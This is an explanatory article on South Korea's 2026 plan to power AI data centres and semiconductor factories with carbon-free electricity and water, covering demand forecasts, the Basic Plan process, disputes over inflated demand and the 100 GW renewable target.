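# South Korea's plan to power its AI buildout with clean energy

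## What South Korea announced on 4 August 2026

On 4 August 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Climate, Energy and Environment presented President Lee Jae-myung with a plan to supply the country's AI data centres and semiconductor factories with carbon-free electricity and the water they need for cooling and manufacturing. The minister, Kim Sung-whan, wants to make South Korea an "electrostate", meaning a country that runs its industry, transport and buildings on carbon-free electricity and treats power supply as a strategic asset. Data centres and chip factories use a lot of electricity around the clock, and Korean power stations still burn a lot of coal and gas to produce it.

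Jung (2026) covered the briefing for the Korea Times in *Korea unveils plan to power AI boom entirely with clean energy*. The reported measures can be grouped roughly as follows.

| Subject | What the ministry intends to do |
|---|---|
| Renewable power | Reach 100 gigawatts of capacity ahead of schedule, with large solar farms on reclaimed land and in border regions, more rooftop panels and faster offshore wind development |
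| Nuclear power | Keep reactors as a steady supply; review further reactors, small modular ones included, in the next national electricity plan |
| Grid | Build transmission lines before demand arrives, so that data centres and factories can connect at once |
| Storage | Add batteries and pumped-storage hydropower, which pumps water uphill when power is plentiful and runs it back through turbines later |
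| Prices | Overhaul electricity pricing and set up a dedicated regulator |
| Water | Link existing water systems, reuse more wastewater, build groundwater storage dams and mobile desalination units |
| Industry and materials | Bring low-carbon technology into steel, petrochemicals, refining, cement and chips; spread electric vehicles and heat pumps; recover critical minerals from waste |

Jung gives a number only for the first row. Eco-Business' *South Korea targets 10 GW of new solar capacity* adds a second figure, the one in its title, and reports industrial tariffs that differ by region and a separate tariff for data centres. Kim said on the day of the announcement that an outline of the regional tariff would follow within the month, according to 이데일리's *김성환 “지역별 전기요금제 이달 윤곽…신규 원전 추진도 공론화”* (2026).

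### A half-year work plan

김 (2026), in *[업무보고] 기후부, AI 데이터센터·반도체 전력망 선제 확충…지역별 차등요금제 도입*, writing for the news agency Newspim, identifies the document behind the briefing as the climate ministry's major work plan for the second half of 2026, which the ministry presented in the guest hall of the Blue House, the presidential office. Such presentations are routine. The justice ministry presented its own second-half plan in the same hall the next day, and its press release, 법무부's *일상을 안전하게, 변화는 확실하게* (2026), deals with phone fraud, drug crime and price-fixing on flour and sugar.

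In a work plan, a ministry tells the president what it intends to do over the next six months. The plan isn't a law and doesn't fund construction. Several of the August measures also depend on people outside the ministry. A new regulator would presumably require an act of the National Assembly, and transmission lines require a grid company to pay for them and nearby towns to accept them.

Much of the plan predates August. Kim gave the president the ministry's previous work report on 17 December 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *2026 Major Policy Plans Reported*, that report already included 100 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2030, energy storage, new long-distance transmission lines and a promise to consider regional pricing. In the newspaper's account, AI was a tool for operating the grid and forecasting floods, but by August it had become the main reason for building the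 power supply.

On 13 July Kim reported to the president on electricity and water for advanced industry at a meeting on the national budget, according to 이 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]李 대통령, 전기요금 체계 개편 논의 시사…“정책토론 해보자”*, published in the Electronic Times. The August plan put power and water together at the head of the ministry's programme. On 1 October, the ministry's first anniversary and two months after the briefing, Kim announced that it would now begin carrying out the "decarbonised electrostate" in earnest, according to 최 (2026), in *기후부 출범 1년…김성환 장관 "탈탄소 전기국가 박차…녹조대책은 아쉬워"*.

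### Why the plan came in 2026

"Electrostate" is a play on "petrostate", and energy writers use it most often for China. The climate ministry was using the word by late spring. It appears in the title of The Asia Business Daily's *[Lee Jaemyung Administration One Year] "Realizing a Decarbonized Electro-State"*, which covers the ministry's record in the government's first year. The fullest explanation came two weeks after the August briefing, at a public forum in the National Assembly building. 류 (2026) covered the forum for ZDNet Korea in *"산업 입지는 전력이 결정"…AI 시대 '전기국가' 전략 본격화*. The speakers described a state that first improves carbon-free generation, the grid, storage and the software that manages them, and then moves industry, transport and buildings onto electricity.

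Kim told the forum that a company can prepare a chip line or an AI data centre in two or three years but preparing the power for it takes far longer, so the state has to treat electricity as a security asset rather than an accessory to industry. That seems right but incomplete, because it also means the state has to commit to power plants and transmission lines before anyone knows how many of the factories will open, which makes a wrong forecast more expensive. Lim Jae-min, secretary-general of the Energy Transition Forum, objected on similar grounds, saying that when industry asks for more power, the government should first work out whether the demand is necessary, because adding equipment alone will soon run into limits.

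The pressure to commit early comes from the government's own investment drive. In 2026 it launched three "mega-projects", very large investments in AI and semiconductors that include a chip complex in Honam, the sunny and windy southwest of the country. The Korea Energy Economics Institute, a state research body, expects them to add electricity demand equal to more than 40% of what South Korea generated in 2025. When the government was setting up the climate ministry, Kim spoke of national electricity demand rising to between 2 and 2.3 times its level at the time, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Climate, Energy, and Environment to Take Over Nuclear Power Affairs*. By September 2026 Kim thought it might nearly triple, with electric transport and heating adding to demand from chips, data centres and robots.

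War in the Middle East was a second reason. South Korea imports 93% of its primary energy (energy before power stations and refineries convert it). Shin (2026), a deputy director at the climate ministry, says in the slides *Korea's Electric Power Policy and Grid Modernization* that the war exposed how vulnerable this makes the country. On 6 April the government responded to the energy crisis by bringing forward its 100-gigawatt target (*정부, 재생에너지 2030년까지 20%로 확대···100GW 조기 달성*, 2026).

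Korean power stations burn a great deal of imported gas but hardly any oil, so oil is a good argument for a power plan only once cars and heating run on electricity. Shin's slides list both aims, with electric vehicles making up 40% of new car sales by 2030 and heat pumps replacing gas heating. Electrifying cars and heating for security of supply would also increase demand for carbon-free power, and they would compete with AI data centres for electricity from the same plants.

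The third reason is that one ministry now handles both climate and energy policy. Until the autumn of 2025, one ministry handled industry and energy and another handled the environment. The Asia Business Daily's *Planning and Execution Now Handled by a Single Ministry* describes the opening of the climate ministry on 1 October 2025 with both responsibilities. 김 (2026), in *[단독] 기후·에너지 데이터 폭증에 ‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 신설 추진* confirms that it took over the energy side of the trade and industry ministry. Nuclear power policy moved with it. The environment ministry was already responsible for water, which explains why a plan for AI electricity also covers desalination units. Kim, as minister, is now responsible both for keeping the factories running and for cutting national greenhouse gas emissions by 53 to 61% from their 2018 level by 2035.

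### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and the present power mix

The debate uses two units, which politicians on every side mix up. A gigawatt (GW) measures how fast a plant can produce electricity, or how fast a factory uses it, at a given moment. A large Korean reactor produces about 1.4 GW. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount of electricity. A plant that produced 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would deliver 8.76 TWh.

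No plant does. The capacity factor is the ratio between what a plant delivers in a year and what it would deliver at full power all year, and it differs enormously between technologies. The Korea Energy Economics Institute's projection, which 류 reports, implies that each gigawatt of a mix of four-fifths solar and one-fifth wind yields about 1.5 TWh a year. Dividing 1.5 by 8.76 gives a capacity factor of 17%. Suppose a 1.4 GW reactor runs at 85%, a reasonable figure for a reactor without long outages:

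1.4 × 8.76 × 0.85 ≈ 10.4 TWh a year

It would take about 7 GW of that solar and wind mix, five times the reactor's capacity, to match the reactor's yearly output. Comparing a renewable capacity target with a data centre's consumption requires the same conversion, because a data centre may run close to its full draw day and night, which a solar panel cannot do.

South Korea generated 596 TWh in 2025. Renewable sources supplied 10.5% of electricity in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[2025 Audit] Climate Minister* (2025), a low figure for a rich country. Nuclear reactors supplied a little under a third that year, and coal and gas somewhat more than a quarter each. A data centre that draws its power from the Korean grid therefore runs on a mix that is more than half fossil fuels. It can't draw only clean power, because electricity from every plant flows into the same wires. When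 a government or a company says that clean power runs a building, it means that somebody has matched the building's consumption, on paper, with the output of particular plants. How strict the claim is depends on which plants count and over what period consumption and output are matched.

### What Kim promised

The strongest word in the Korea Times headline, "entirely", appears nowhere else in Jung's article, including in the remarks it quotes from Kim. Kim told the president that "stable supplies of clean electricity and water are essential to supporting the AI revolution" and said that South Korea should become "the first country to realize a future where clean energy powers AI". In Jung's paraphrase, the ministry would meet the fast-growing demand from AI with decarbonised sources. These are statements of direction, and "entirely" is the headline's wording rather than a commitment by the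 ministry.

The government also said that afternoon that it would consider a gas-fired power station in Gwangju, the largest city in Honam, if the mega-projects needed one, according to 서울신문's *신규 원전·LNG 발전소 건설 연내 확정… 지역별 산업요금제 하반기 ‘시동’* (2026). This also suggests that it had not promised to run its chip factories on clean power alone.

Kim was more specific in a September interview with the Electronic Times (이 (2026), *[창간특집 인터뷰] 김성환 기후부 장관 “AI 시대, 전력수요 3배 가까이 늘 수도”*). Kim said that AI needs electricity as people need food, but that this was no reason to run coal plants harder or to slow the response to climate change. The ministry would meet the new demand by expanding renewables on a large scale and using nuclear power to complement them, not by expanding coal or gas generation.

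In the August plan, "clean" means carbon-free, which includes nuclear power as well as renewable sources such as sun, wind and water. But a factory can't use nuclear power to satisfy foreign customers who ask for renewable electricity. In 2024, about a tenth of Korean electricity was renewable and a little over two-fifths was carbon-free.

Kim did not say whether clean power would have to match consumption over a whole year or in every hour. The two standards give very different results for a user that never switches off. For example, a data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Suppose its owner contracts with a solar farm that delivers the same amount each day, all of it in ten hours of daylight, at an average of 240 megawatts. Under annual matching, the owner can advertise 100% solar power. Under hourly matching, the farm covers the data centre's demand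 for only ten hours a day, or 1,000 megawatt-hours, which is 42% of its consumption. The farm's other 1,400 megawatt-hours go to other users during the day, and at night the data centre draws on whatever plants are running, which in South Korea include coal and gas.

Batteries can close the gap by storing those 1,400 megawatt-hours at midday for use at night, but they add cost. Nuclear plants narrow it by running around the clock. Neither is a small addition to a solar programme. The Asia Business Daily's *Exporting Nuclear Power, Renewables, and Power Grids as a Package* (2026) reports that in January Minister Kim called it "extremely challenging" to operate the grid on solar power alone.

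Solar passed 50% of South Korea's electricity supply at midday for the first time in early 2026, according to Shin, and the ministry lowered daytime prices to encourage people to use the surplus. Over the whole of 2024, all renewables together supplied about a tenth of the country's electricity. The country can therefore have too much solar power at midday while still having far too little clean power over the year. More panels would add to the midday surplus without supplying power at night.

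The promise most likely means that, over a year and across the country, carbon-free output should rise at least as fast as AI raises electricity demand, so that coal and gas plants don't burn more because of AI. The ministry could keep that promise with a gas plant in Gwangju if the plant ran rarely or gas plants elsewhere ran less. It would break an hourly promise in any hour when the chip factories relied on the gas plant. Nothing Kim said on 4 August, at least as Jung reports it, commits the ministry to the hourly standard.

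### Who generates and sells the power, and what a Basic Plan does

Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), a state-controlled company, owns the transmission and distribution grid, rather than the climate ministry. It sells electricity to nearly every home and business in South Korea, and its subsidiaries generate most of the country's electricity. One subsidiary, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, runs the reactors, and five others run mainly coal and gas plants. Private companies own the other plants, including many gas plants and most of the solar and wind farms. The Korea Power Exchange, a separate body, operates the wholesale market and decides from hour to hour which plants run.

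The ministry plans to merge the state generating companies. 이데일리's *김성환 “2030년 재생에너지 100GW 조기 달성…발전사 통합 추진”* (2026) reported that Kim repeated this intention on 6 October, along with the promise to reach 100 GW early. The five thermal companies own the coal plants that the government means to close by 2040, so someone has to decide what happens to their staff and sites afterwards. Until the merger, if the ministry wants a power line or a plant built, it has to work through KEPCO, its subsidiaries and private developers, and through the one planning document that they all have to take into account.

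That document is the Basic Plan for Electricity Supply and Demand, which Korean law requires. According to World Nuclear News' *Plans for two new reactors confirmed by South Korea*, the government uses it to set out the country's generating facilities for the next fifteen years and revises it every two years. The planners forecast demand, add a reserve margin for breakdowns and cold spells, and subtract the plants that exist or are under construction. They then decide which technologies should fill the gap and which lines have to carry the power. The 11th plan covers 2024 to 2038 and includes two new large reactors. A large plant has little prospect of being built unless the plan includes it, and any plant in the plan still needs a site, a licence and an owner with money.

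The process is slow. Officials published a draft of the 11th plan in May 2024 but took it to the National Assembly only in February 2025. The 12th plan, for 2026 to 2040, will have to set figures for what the August plan intends. The government says it will cover renewables, nuclear power and grid expansion together (이, 2026, *메가프로젝트 전력수요 38GW 더 는다…김성환 “전력은 국가 안보자산”*). Kim said in the September interview that it would also specify how much coal and gas will be cut. On 4 August the government promised to decide on new reactors before the end of the year.

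On 18 August, two weeks after the briefing, Kim said that the ministry had still not settled the mix and that the plan would have to go through its legal procedures, including review by the National Assembly, as The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Sung-hwan* reported. The 12th plan was still unfinished in early December. The ministry was also recalculating how much electricity the country will need, which is the first step in any Basic Plan and the one on which the rest depends.

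## How much electricity the AI and chip projects would use

The climate ministry published a first demand forecast for the 12th Basic Plan in April 2026, but it was out of date by the end of June. On 29 June President Lee announced three investment programmes at the Blue House, with the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group beside him. *"서남권 800조원 등 전례 없는 투자"⋯반도체·피지컬AI·AI데이터센터 대도약* (안, 2026) describes the three "mega-projects": semiconductors, "physical AI" (robots and other machines that run on AI) and AI data centres. *"韓 대도약 전환점"…서남권 800兆 반도체·AI센터 띄운다(종합)* (여, 손 and 이, 2026) reports that Lee promised to oversee them personally.

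### What the companies said they would build

The semiconductor programme is the most expensive. Samsung and SK hynix, the country's two big memory chip makers, are each to build two factories in Honam (박, 2026, in *산업장관 "서남권에 800조원 투자…삼성·SK 팹 2기씩 건설"*). Including suppliers and training, the programme is expected to cost 800 trillion won, more than a quarter of South Korea's annual economic output. Samsung's share is about 425 trillion won, and it has chosen Gwangju as its site (정, 2026, in *삼성·SK "AI 시대 서남권 키운다"···반도체 청사진 공개(종합)*).

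The government also wants the companies to speed up construction at Yongin, the chip cluster south of Seoul. The last factory would open seven years earlier than planned in one of Yongin's two industrial complexes and twelve years earlier in the other. This affects the forecasts because a factory that opens in the 2030s instead of the 2040s falls within the period the 12th plan covers.

Three companies signed up to build the data centres. In the first phase, SK is to build 5 GW, the energy group GS 2.4 GW and the internet company Naver 1 GW, for a total of 8.4 GW. The companies put the cost at about 550 trillion won, including money they still have to raise from outside investors. In a second phase, SK would expand to 15 GW by 2035, bringing the total to 18.4 GW. More than four-fifths of that capacity depends on SK, and more than half depends on the second phase, which only SK has proposed.

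Physical AI is a much smaller part of the debate about electricity, and the demand forecasts don't list it separately. The government wants a robot factory at Saemangeum, a stretch of reclaimed land on the west coast, and at least a thousand new industrial robots a year.

*서남권 800조 투자?* (최, 2026) reports that politicians and environmental groups began objecting the same day, under a headline that includes the term "arm-twisting" for the treatment of the conglomerates. If the companies were pressured to announce more than they would have chosen to build, their announcements are a poor guide to how much electricity they will use.

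Early reports put the power requirement at 24.7 GW. This consists of 18.4 GW for the data centres and 6.3 GW for the four chip factories in Honam (이, 2026, *12차 전기본 막바지…추가 원전 기대에 두산에너빌리티 '주목'*). Each factory would need almost 1.6 GW on average, more than a large reactor produces. The total excludes chip factories outside Honam, such as those in Yongin. Forecasts that included the other clusters were much higher.

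### The Korea Energy Economics Institute's estimate

Park Woo-young of the Korea Energy Economics Institute presented the best-known of these totals on 20 August at the forum in the National Assembly building. According to 류, Park expects the data centres to reach 18.4 GW by 2035 and use about 121 TWh a year, and the chip clusters to reach 20 GW by 2041 and use about 140 TWh a year. The combined total is 38.4 GW and roughly 260 TWh a year.

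Dividing the yearly consumption by what the same sites would use at full power all year gives their load factor, which is the capacity factor's counterpart for users of electricity:

Data centres: 121 ÷ (18.4 × 8.76) ≈ 75%

Chip factories: 140 ÷ (20 × 8.76) ≈ 80%

These figures are high but plausible. A data centre rarely draws everything its connection allows, because the owner keeps some capacity in reserve, fills the halls gradually and doesn't run every server at full load. A site with a load factor of 75% can still run around the clock. Park expects both kinds of site to do so, raising the country's minimum electricity demand.

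An annual demand of 260 TWh is an average draw of about 30 GW and equals about 44% of the electricity South Korea generated in 2025. Around 25 large reactors running at 85% of capacity would produce that much. The institute estimates that the government's 100 GW of renewable capacity would yield about 150 TWh.

However, Park's total assumes that every announced project is built at full size and on schedule. SK's second phase, planned for the 2030s, accounts for about a quarter of the total. Without it, the data centres would have 10 GW less capacity and, at the same load factor, use about 66 TWh a year less, which would reduce the total from 260 to about 195 TWh.

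### The forecast for the 12th Basic Plan

Later that day, the committee drafting the 12th Basic Plan published its own revised forecast. It focuses on peak demand, the highest level that demand reaches at any moment of the year, because the country needs enough plants to meet it. The committee now expects a peak in 2040 of 158.4 GW in its base scenario and 165 GW in its high one. Four months earlier, in April, it had expected 131.8 GW and 138.2 GW, so both forecasts rose by about 27 GW, or about a fifth.

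Money Today's *Projected 70% Increase in Peak Power Demand by 2040* (2026) and The Asia Business Daily's *"Impact of Mega Projects" Maximum Power Demand Up 19.4%* break down the projected rise in peak power demand.

| Peak demand in 2040 (GW) | April, base | April, high | August, base | August, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand that follows economic growth | 124.8 | 131.2 | 125.8 | 132.5 |
| Extra demand from advanced industry, mainly chips | 4.0 | 3.7 | 24.6 | 24.3 |
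| Extra demand from AI data centres | 4.0 | 4.0 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Switching transport, heating and industry to electricity | 17.2 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Published total | 131.8 | 138.2 | 158.4 | 165.0 |

The columns don't add up to their totals. In the August base scenario the four components come to 179.3 GW, about 21 GW more than the committee's figure. Korean planners normally subtract the savings they expect from efficiency programmes and from paying users to cut back at peak times, which presumably explains the difference. If so, the forecast relies on savings nearly twice as large as all the demand added for AI data centres.

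Most of the increase comes from chip factories, although public debate has centred on AI data centres. The committee raised its figure for advanced industry by 20.6 GW and its figure for data centres by 7.9 GW. A better growth outlook from the Korea Development Institute, a state economic research body, added only about 1 GW.

#### Why 18.4 GW became 11.9 GW

The government announced 18.4 GW of data centres in June, but the committee added only 11.9 GW for them.

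The main one is that the committee left out the second phase. By August it knew of plans for 20.8 GW of contracted power, the maximum that a customer may draw under its agreement with KEPCO. It considered 10.8 GW of this for the 12th plan, as the first phase, and left the other 10 GW to the next plan. Choi Yong-ok of Chung-Ang University, who presented the forecast, cited uncertainty about future investment as a reason for this kind of staging. The committee said it had included only projects whose plans were already concrete.

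The other reason is that the two figures measure different things. The 18.4 GW is the size of the projects, and the 11.9 GW is what the committee expects data centres to add to peak national demand, beyond their ordinary growth. The 11.9 GW also seems to include the 4 GW that the committee had expected before anyone announced a mega-project. The 7.9 GW that the committee added in August is 73% of the 10.8 GW in the first phase, so it may have assumed that the new data centres would draw about three-quarters of their contracted power, which would match the load factor in Park's estimate.

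It counted 92% of the contracted power for chip projects as feasible enough to include, compared with 52% for data centres. The chip figure is 36.8 GW out of about 40 GW contracted for Yongin, Honam and the factory extensions at Pyeongtaek and Cheongju.

#### How the two estimates compare

In April the committee expected the country to consume 657.6 to 694.1 TWh in 2040, according to The Korea Times' *Power demand forecast to increase nearly 30% by 2040* (2026). 비즈한국's *Inflated by 6 Times Due to 'Rosy' Semiconductor Outlook?* reports an August figure of 847.3 TWh for the base scenario. That is about 40% more than South Korea generated in 2025, so Kim's September remark that demand might nearly triple must refer to a later date or to a much broader shift to electricity than the committee expects by 2040.

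In the August figure, advanced industry adds 170.5 TWh and data centres add 84.9 TWh, for a total of about 255 TWh, close to Park's 260. The totals agree partly by coincidence. Park's estimate is higher than the committee's for data centres (121 TWh against 84.9) and lower for chip factories (140 TWh against 170.5), and the two differences nearly cancel out. Both estimates also start from the companies' own plans, so neither is an independent check on whether the companies will build.

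### How far above today's peak

The record for peak demand is 97.1 GW. Herald Business dates it to 20 August "last year", but Money Today gives 95.9 GW as the highest peak of 2025, so the record must be from August 2024. The ministry expected demand to break the record in summer 2026 and forecast 98.8 GW for the third week of August.

Electricity demand reached 95.3 GW in summer 2026, the fifth-highest level on record, according to 이데일리's *‘휴가 특수’보다 강한 폭염…올여름 전력수요 95.3GW까지 치솟아* (2026). The extreme heat came while many factories were closed for the summer holidays. Without that fall in industrial use, demand would probably have passed 100 GW, so a hot week in a normal working month could break the record. Still, a forecast for that summer was 3.5 GW too high, nearly as much as the committee's whole April addition for AI data centres in 2040.

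Newspapers disagree about how large an increase 165 GW would be. Money Today reports 70%, starting from the 95.9 GW of 2025, while 서울신문's *메가 프로젝트 전력 수요 60% 증가… “대형 원전 19기분 더 필요”* (2026) reports 60%. The 60% figure fits a starting point of about 104 GW, which The Korea Times' editorial *Korea's AI ambition faces power crunch* (2026) gives as the all-time peak. The Korea Times doesn't explain its figure, but it probably includes demand that the usual statistics miss because rooftop panels and other small solar plants meet it outside the wholesale market.

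A higher peak means more plants, and more than one gigawatt of plant for each gigawatt of demand. The 11th plan used a reserve margin of 22%. Money Today applied the same margin to the new forecast:

165 × 1.22 ≈ 201 GW

The plants that the 11th plan foresees for 2038 total 147.5 GW, counted the same way, so the country would be more than 50 GW short in 2040. Because of the margin, if the 7.9 GW of demand that the committee added for data centres never materialises, South Korea will have built or contracted for nearly 10 GW of plants it doesn't need.

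### Applications for power that nobody will use

Even before the mega-projects, companies asked for far more electricity than they needed. 김 (2026), in *AIDC·반도체 산단에 ‘전력 허수 경보’…정밀 수요예측 체계 시급*, reports that by the end of 2023 developers had requested power for 732 new data centres by 2029. The requests averaged 67 MW and totalled 49.4 GW, half of the country's record peak demand.

Most of these data centres will probably never be built. An audit at KEPCO found that 67.7% of the notices of electricity use it examined did not represent real demand. Developers have good reason to apply early and repeatedly, since a promised grid connection raises a plot's value. A developer who hasn't chosen a site can also apply for several and build on only one.

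KEPCO can't connect everyone who applies. In August 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily, 117 data centres had applied to it for 7.3 GW by 2027, and it thought it could supply 76 of them, with a total of 4.7 GW. This count of applications is so much smaller than the one for the end of 2023 that the two must be based on different definitions of an application, which is another reason to treat such totals with care.

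Applying the audit's percentage to the 49.4 GW would leave about 16 GW of real demand, an estimate too crude to rely on because the audit counted notices rather than gigawatts. One large genuine project can request more power than dozens of small speculative ones. An audit of speculative developers is also a poor guide to the mega-projects. SK, GS and Naver are large companies that made their promises in front of the president, and they aren't trying to raise land prices. If their plans are inflated, the likelier causes are political pressure, optimism about AI and the advantage of reserving power before competitors do.

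### The dispute over inflated demand

At the August forum, Sung Won-ki, an emeritus professor at Kangwon National University, asked from the audience whether the planners were overstating demand again, this time because of AI and chips. According to Ryu, Park replied that the country needs storage, other flexible resources and steady carbon-free power alongside renewables, which may well be true but doesn't address whether the demand forecast is too high.

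비즈한국 reported the critics' objections in more detail. Kim Byung-kwon, director of the Reform Platform for a Green Future, said that the mega-projects are based on uncritical acceptance of a handful of companies' hopes during a boom in AI and memory chips, and that nobody can guarantee the boom will last. Kim thinks even the first phase of data centres needs to be reassessed. The concern about the boom is fair for memory chips in particular, because the market regularly swings from shortage to glut and chipmakers cut investment when prices fall.

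Another objection is that the committee published a base scenario and a high one but no low one. This omission looks worse given the table above, where the figure for data centres is 11.9 GW in both scenarios and the figure for chips barely changes. Faster economic growth accounts for nearly all of the difference between 158.4 and 165 GW, so the range leaves out the disputed question of how much electricity the data centres and chip factories will need. A useful low scenario would assume that at least one of the large data-centre projects fails and that a chipmaker postpones a factory or two.

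Critics also suspect double counting. South Korea's economic growth depends heavily on semiconductors, so a model that derives electricity demand from growth already includes some chip factories, and adding the companies' plans may count them twice. The committee seems to have allowed for this at least in part. It describes its figure for advanced industry as a net increase, and that figure is slightly lower in the scenario with faster growth, as one would expect if the planners subtract what the growth model already covers. For data centres, *韩国将2040年最大电力需求预测上调至165G吉瓦* (2026), a Chinese report republished by 东方财富网, gives a total peak of 14.2 GW in 2040, of which 11.9 GW is additional to the trend, so the committee treated the remaining 2.3 GW as ordinary growth.

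Outsiders can't tell whether the committee subtracted enough. Han Ga-hee of Solutions for Our Climate, a Korean climate organisation, complains that the government doesn't release the information independent experts would need to judge whether the figures are too high or too low. I think this is the most important objection, because the others would be much easier to settle if the models and data were public. The companies may have good reasons to keep individual building schedules secret, but the committee could still publish its growth model, the load factors it assumed and the share of each project it counted.

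The government's main reply, from Kim Sung-hwan, is that power takes far longer to prepare than a data centre. That is a good reason to start slow projects early, but a weaker one for counting every announced project, because a company that can build in three years can cancel even sooner and the power plant would remain. Han warns that KEPCO, which already has about 200 trillion won of debt, would then have to pay for idle plants, and that its customers or taxpayers would eventually bear the cost.

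Kim Eun-seong, vice representative of the organisation NEXT, proposes moving this risk to the companies. Those that need very large amounts of power would build their own plants and grid connections, and the government would speed up the permits. A company that has to pay for its own power station has a strong reason to plan only for the power it will use. But the proposal would suit the largest companies best, and it could lead them to choose whichever plant they can build fastest, even if it isn't clean.

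The committee proposes deciding in stages. The government can reconsider SK's second phase for the next plan, in about 2028, when it should be clear whether the first phase is under construction. That would leave about seven years before SK's target date of 2035, which is enough time to build solar farms and batteries but hardly enough for a new reactor. The Korea Times editorial went further, calling for regular updates to the forecast as investment plans firm up and planners see how much electricity the new sites use. It warned against both building for speculative projects and leaving real factories without power.

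### Kim's doubts in October

On 26 October, Kim Sung-hwan conceded part of the critics' case at the National Assembly's annual audit of the ministry. Lee Jong-bae, of the opposition People Power Party, asked about the forecast for data centres. Kim replied that companies had made very hopeful estimates when the government announced the mega-projects, and that the planners had taken these into account as far as they could. Since then, he said, less of the demand had turned out to be firm than he had expected. The ministry was still considering how much of the unconfirmed demand to accept, and would find it hard to include all of it in the 12th plan (송, 2026, *기후장관, AIDC 전력전망치 축소 시사…'12차 전기본 연말∼내년초 보고'*).

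This is hard to reconcile with the committee's assurance in August that it had counted only concrete plans. Either its standard for "concrete" was too lenient, or the companies' plans became less certain over the next two months. Kim's account of the planners' approach supports the first explanation.

Kim gave no new figure. If the ministry returned to the 4 GW it expected in April, the 2040 peak would fall by 7.9 GW, to between about 150 and 157 GW. That would still be about 19 GW above the April forecast because of the chip factories. Kim's doubts on 26 October were about data centres, and the chip plans have somewhat firmer backing. In August, Samsung and SK hynix executives signed a power supply deal with KEPCO for Yongin and Honam. The deal shows that the two companies want the electricity, but not that they will build every factory on schedule.

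By mid-November the range of forecasts had hardly narrowed. On 18 November, 김 still cited 30 to 40 GW for data centres and chip complexes together, and called for planners to separate what companies intend to invest from the electricity they will actually use. One difficulty is that data centres that train AI models have a different pattern of demand from those that answer users' requests, so planners need to know what each site will do as well as how large it will be.

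## The target of 100 gigawatts of renewable power by 2030

The government wants 100 GW of renewable capacity by 2030, up from 37 GW at the end of 2025. Most of the new capacity would be solar, because solar farms are quicker to build than reactors or offshore wind farms. Kim included the target in the December 2025 work report, before the mega-projects, and the government restated it at least five times in 2026.

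The ministry's work plan of 1 February has four initiatives. The law firm Shin & Kim lists renewables first, ahead of the grid, the energy transition and nuclear power. Argus' *South Korea sets out 2026 energy transition plan* (2026) reports that the ministry also wanted to reuse the grid connections of coal plants as they close. In April, during the energy crisis, the government promised to reach 100 GW early. Enerdata reports that the government also aimed to get at least 20% of the country's electricity from renewables by 2030, up from 11.4% in 2025.

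On 19 May the ministry published its First Basic Plan for Renewable Energy, as a revised renewable energy law requires. According to *An Ambitious 100GW Renewable Energy Plan Risks Being Undermined* (Kwon, 2026), the plan aims for renewables to supply more than 30% of generation by 2035, divides the 100 GW into regional shares, and allocates 87 GW to solar power. Kwon wrote it for Solutions for Our Climate, which later complained about the secrecy of the demand forecast. Kwon puts the renewable share in 2025 at only 9.8%, presumably because official statistics differ on which sources count.

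The August plan repeated the promise to meet the target early, and on 7 October the government included the target in a much larger programme, the Korean Green Transformation (K-GX). Press reports of these promises don't give a year before 2030, so nobody can yet hold the ministry to an earlier deadline.

### What the 1,000 trillion won is for

K-GX is a strategy for cutting emissions across the whole economy, with about 1,000 trillion won (roughly $745 billion) of funding from 2026 to 2035. *Korea to accelerate renewable energy expansion to 100GW by 2030* (Yi, 2026) describes the sum as government-led investment. *정부, 한국형 녹색대전환(K-GX)에 2035년까지 1000조 투입* (주, 2026) divides it into 200 trillion won from the budget and at least 790 trillion won of "climate finance", also called policy finance. In South Korea, policy finance generally means loans, guarantees and investments from state-backed institutions.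 Companies have to repay the loans, so only a fifth of the total, or about 20 trillion won a year, is public spending in the ordinary sense.

As reported, the strategy gives no separate figure for electricity. The strategy's funding also has to cover hydrogen-based steelmaking, petrochemicals, electric cars, heat pumps, building renovation and support for workers at closing coal plants. More than 70% of the policy finance is meant for small and mid-sized companies, which suits solar developers better than offshore wind, where a single project can cost trillions of won.

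If a gigawatt of solar costs roughly 1.3 trillion won to build, the 56 GW that the ministry still needs would cost about 73 trillion won, or 7% of the K-GX total. Private developers would normally borrow most of that and repay it from electricity sales. The K-GX total is therefore large enough for the solar target, and the harder problems are finding sites, connecting them to the grid and lowering the price.

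김 (2026), in *1000조 쏟는 K-GX…"감축효과는 아직 모른다"*, reports that officials at a briefing the day before the launch couldn't say how they would measure the emission cuts from the 790 trillion won. Oh Il-young, a senior climate ministry official, said it was hard to assign a fixed share of the national emissions target to climate finance. The government also hadn't finished its rules on which projects qualify. K-GX includes company-led "signature projects" worth 220 trillion won, but the government didn't disclose how much of this the companies had already planned to invest. Two weeks later, Lee (2026), in *South Korea's US$744 billion climate change plan faces first financial test*, described the government as trying to attract capital to ambitious projects while limiting the risks.

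### How fast South Korea would have to build

On 26 August the committee drafting the 12th Basic Plan published a provisional outlook to 2040. 이 (2026) reports that capacity is projected to rise about sixfold to 220 GW (*2040년 220GW e에너지 빅뱅 전략…15년간 6배 늘린다*), while 서울신문 (2026) reports a 5.6-fold rise to 236 GW (*재생에너지 보급 속도 낸다…“2040년 현재의 5.6배 급증”*). The larger total includes solar panels whose owners use the power themselves. The breakdown below comes from *S Korea eyes 236 GW renewable buildout* by sxcoal, a Chinese coal-market news service.

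| Capacity (GW) | Latest | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial solar | 31 | 86.7 | 122.2 | 155.3 |
| Onshore wind | 2.1 | 6.1 | 12 | 15.5 |
| Offshore wind | 0.4 | 3.1 | 25 | 45 |
| Total, with hydropower and other sources | 37 | 100 | 163 | 220 |
| Solar for owners' own use, not in the total | 4.6 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 16.3 |

The 2030 column is effectively the government's target. Jo Sang-min, the committee member who presented the outlook, said that the solar projections start from past deployment and an estimated market potential of 271 GW, and also reflect the government's commitment to a faster transition. Past deployment alone would give a much lower figure. South Korea added an average of 3.4 GW a year over the previous five and a half years, according to the Korea Development Institute, while the target requires about 13 GW a year.

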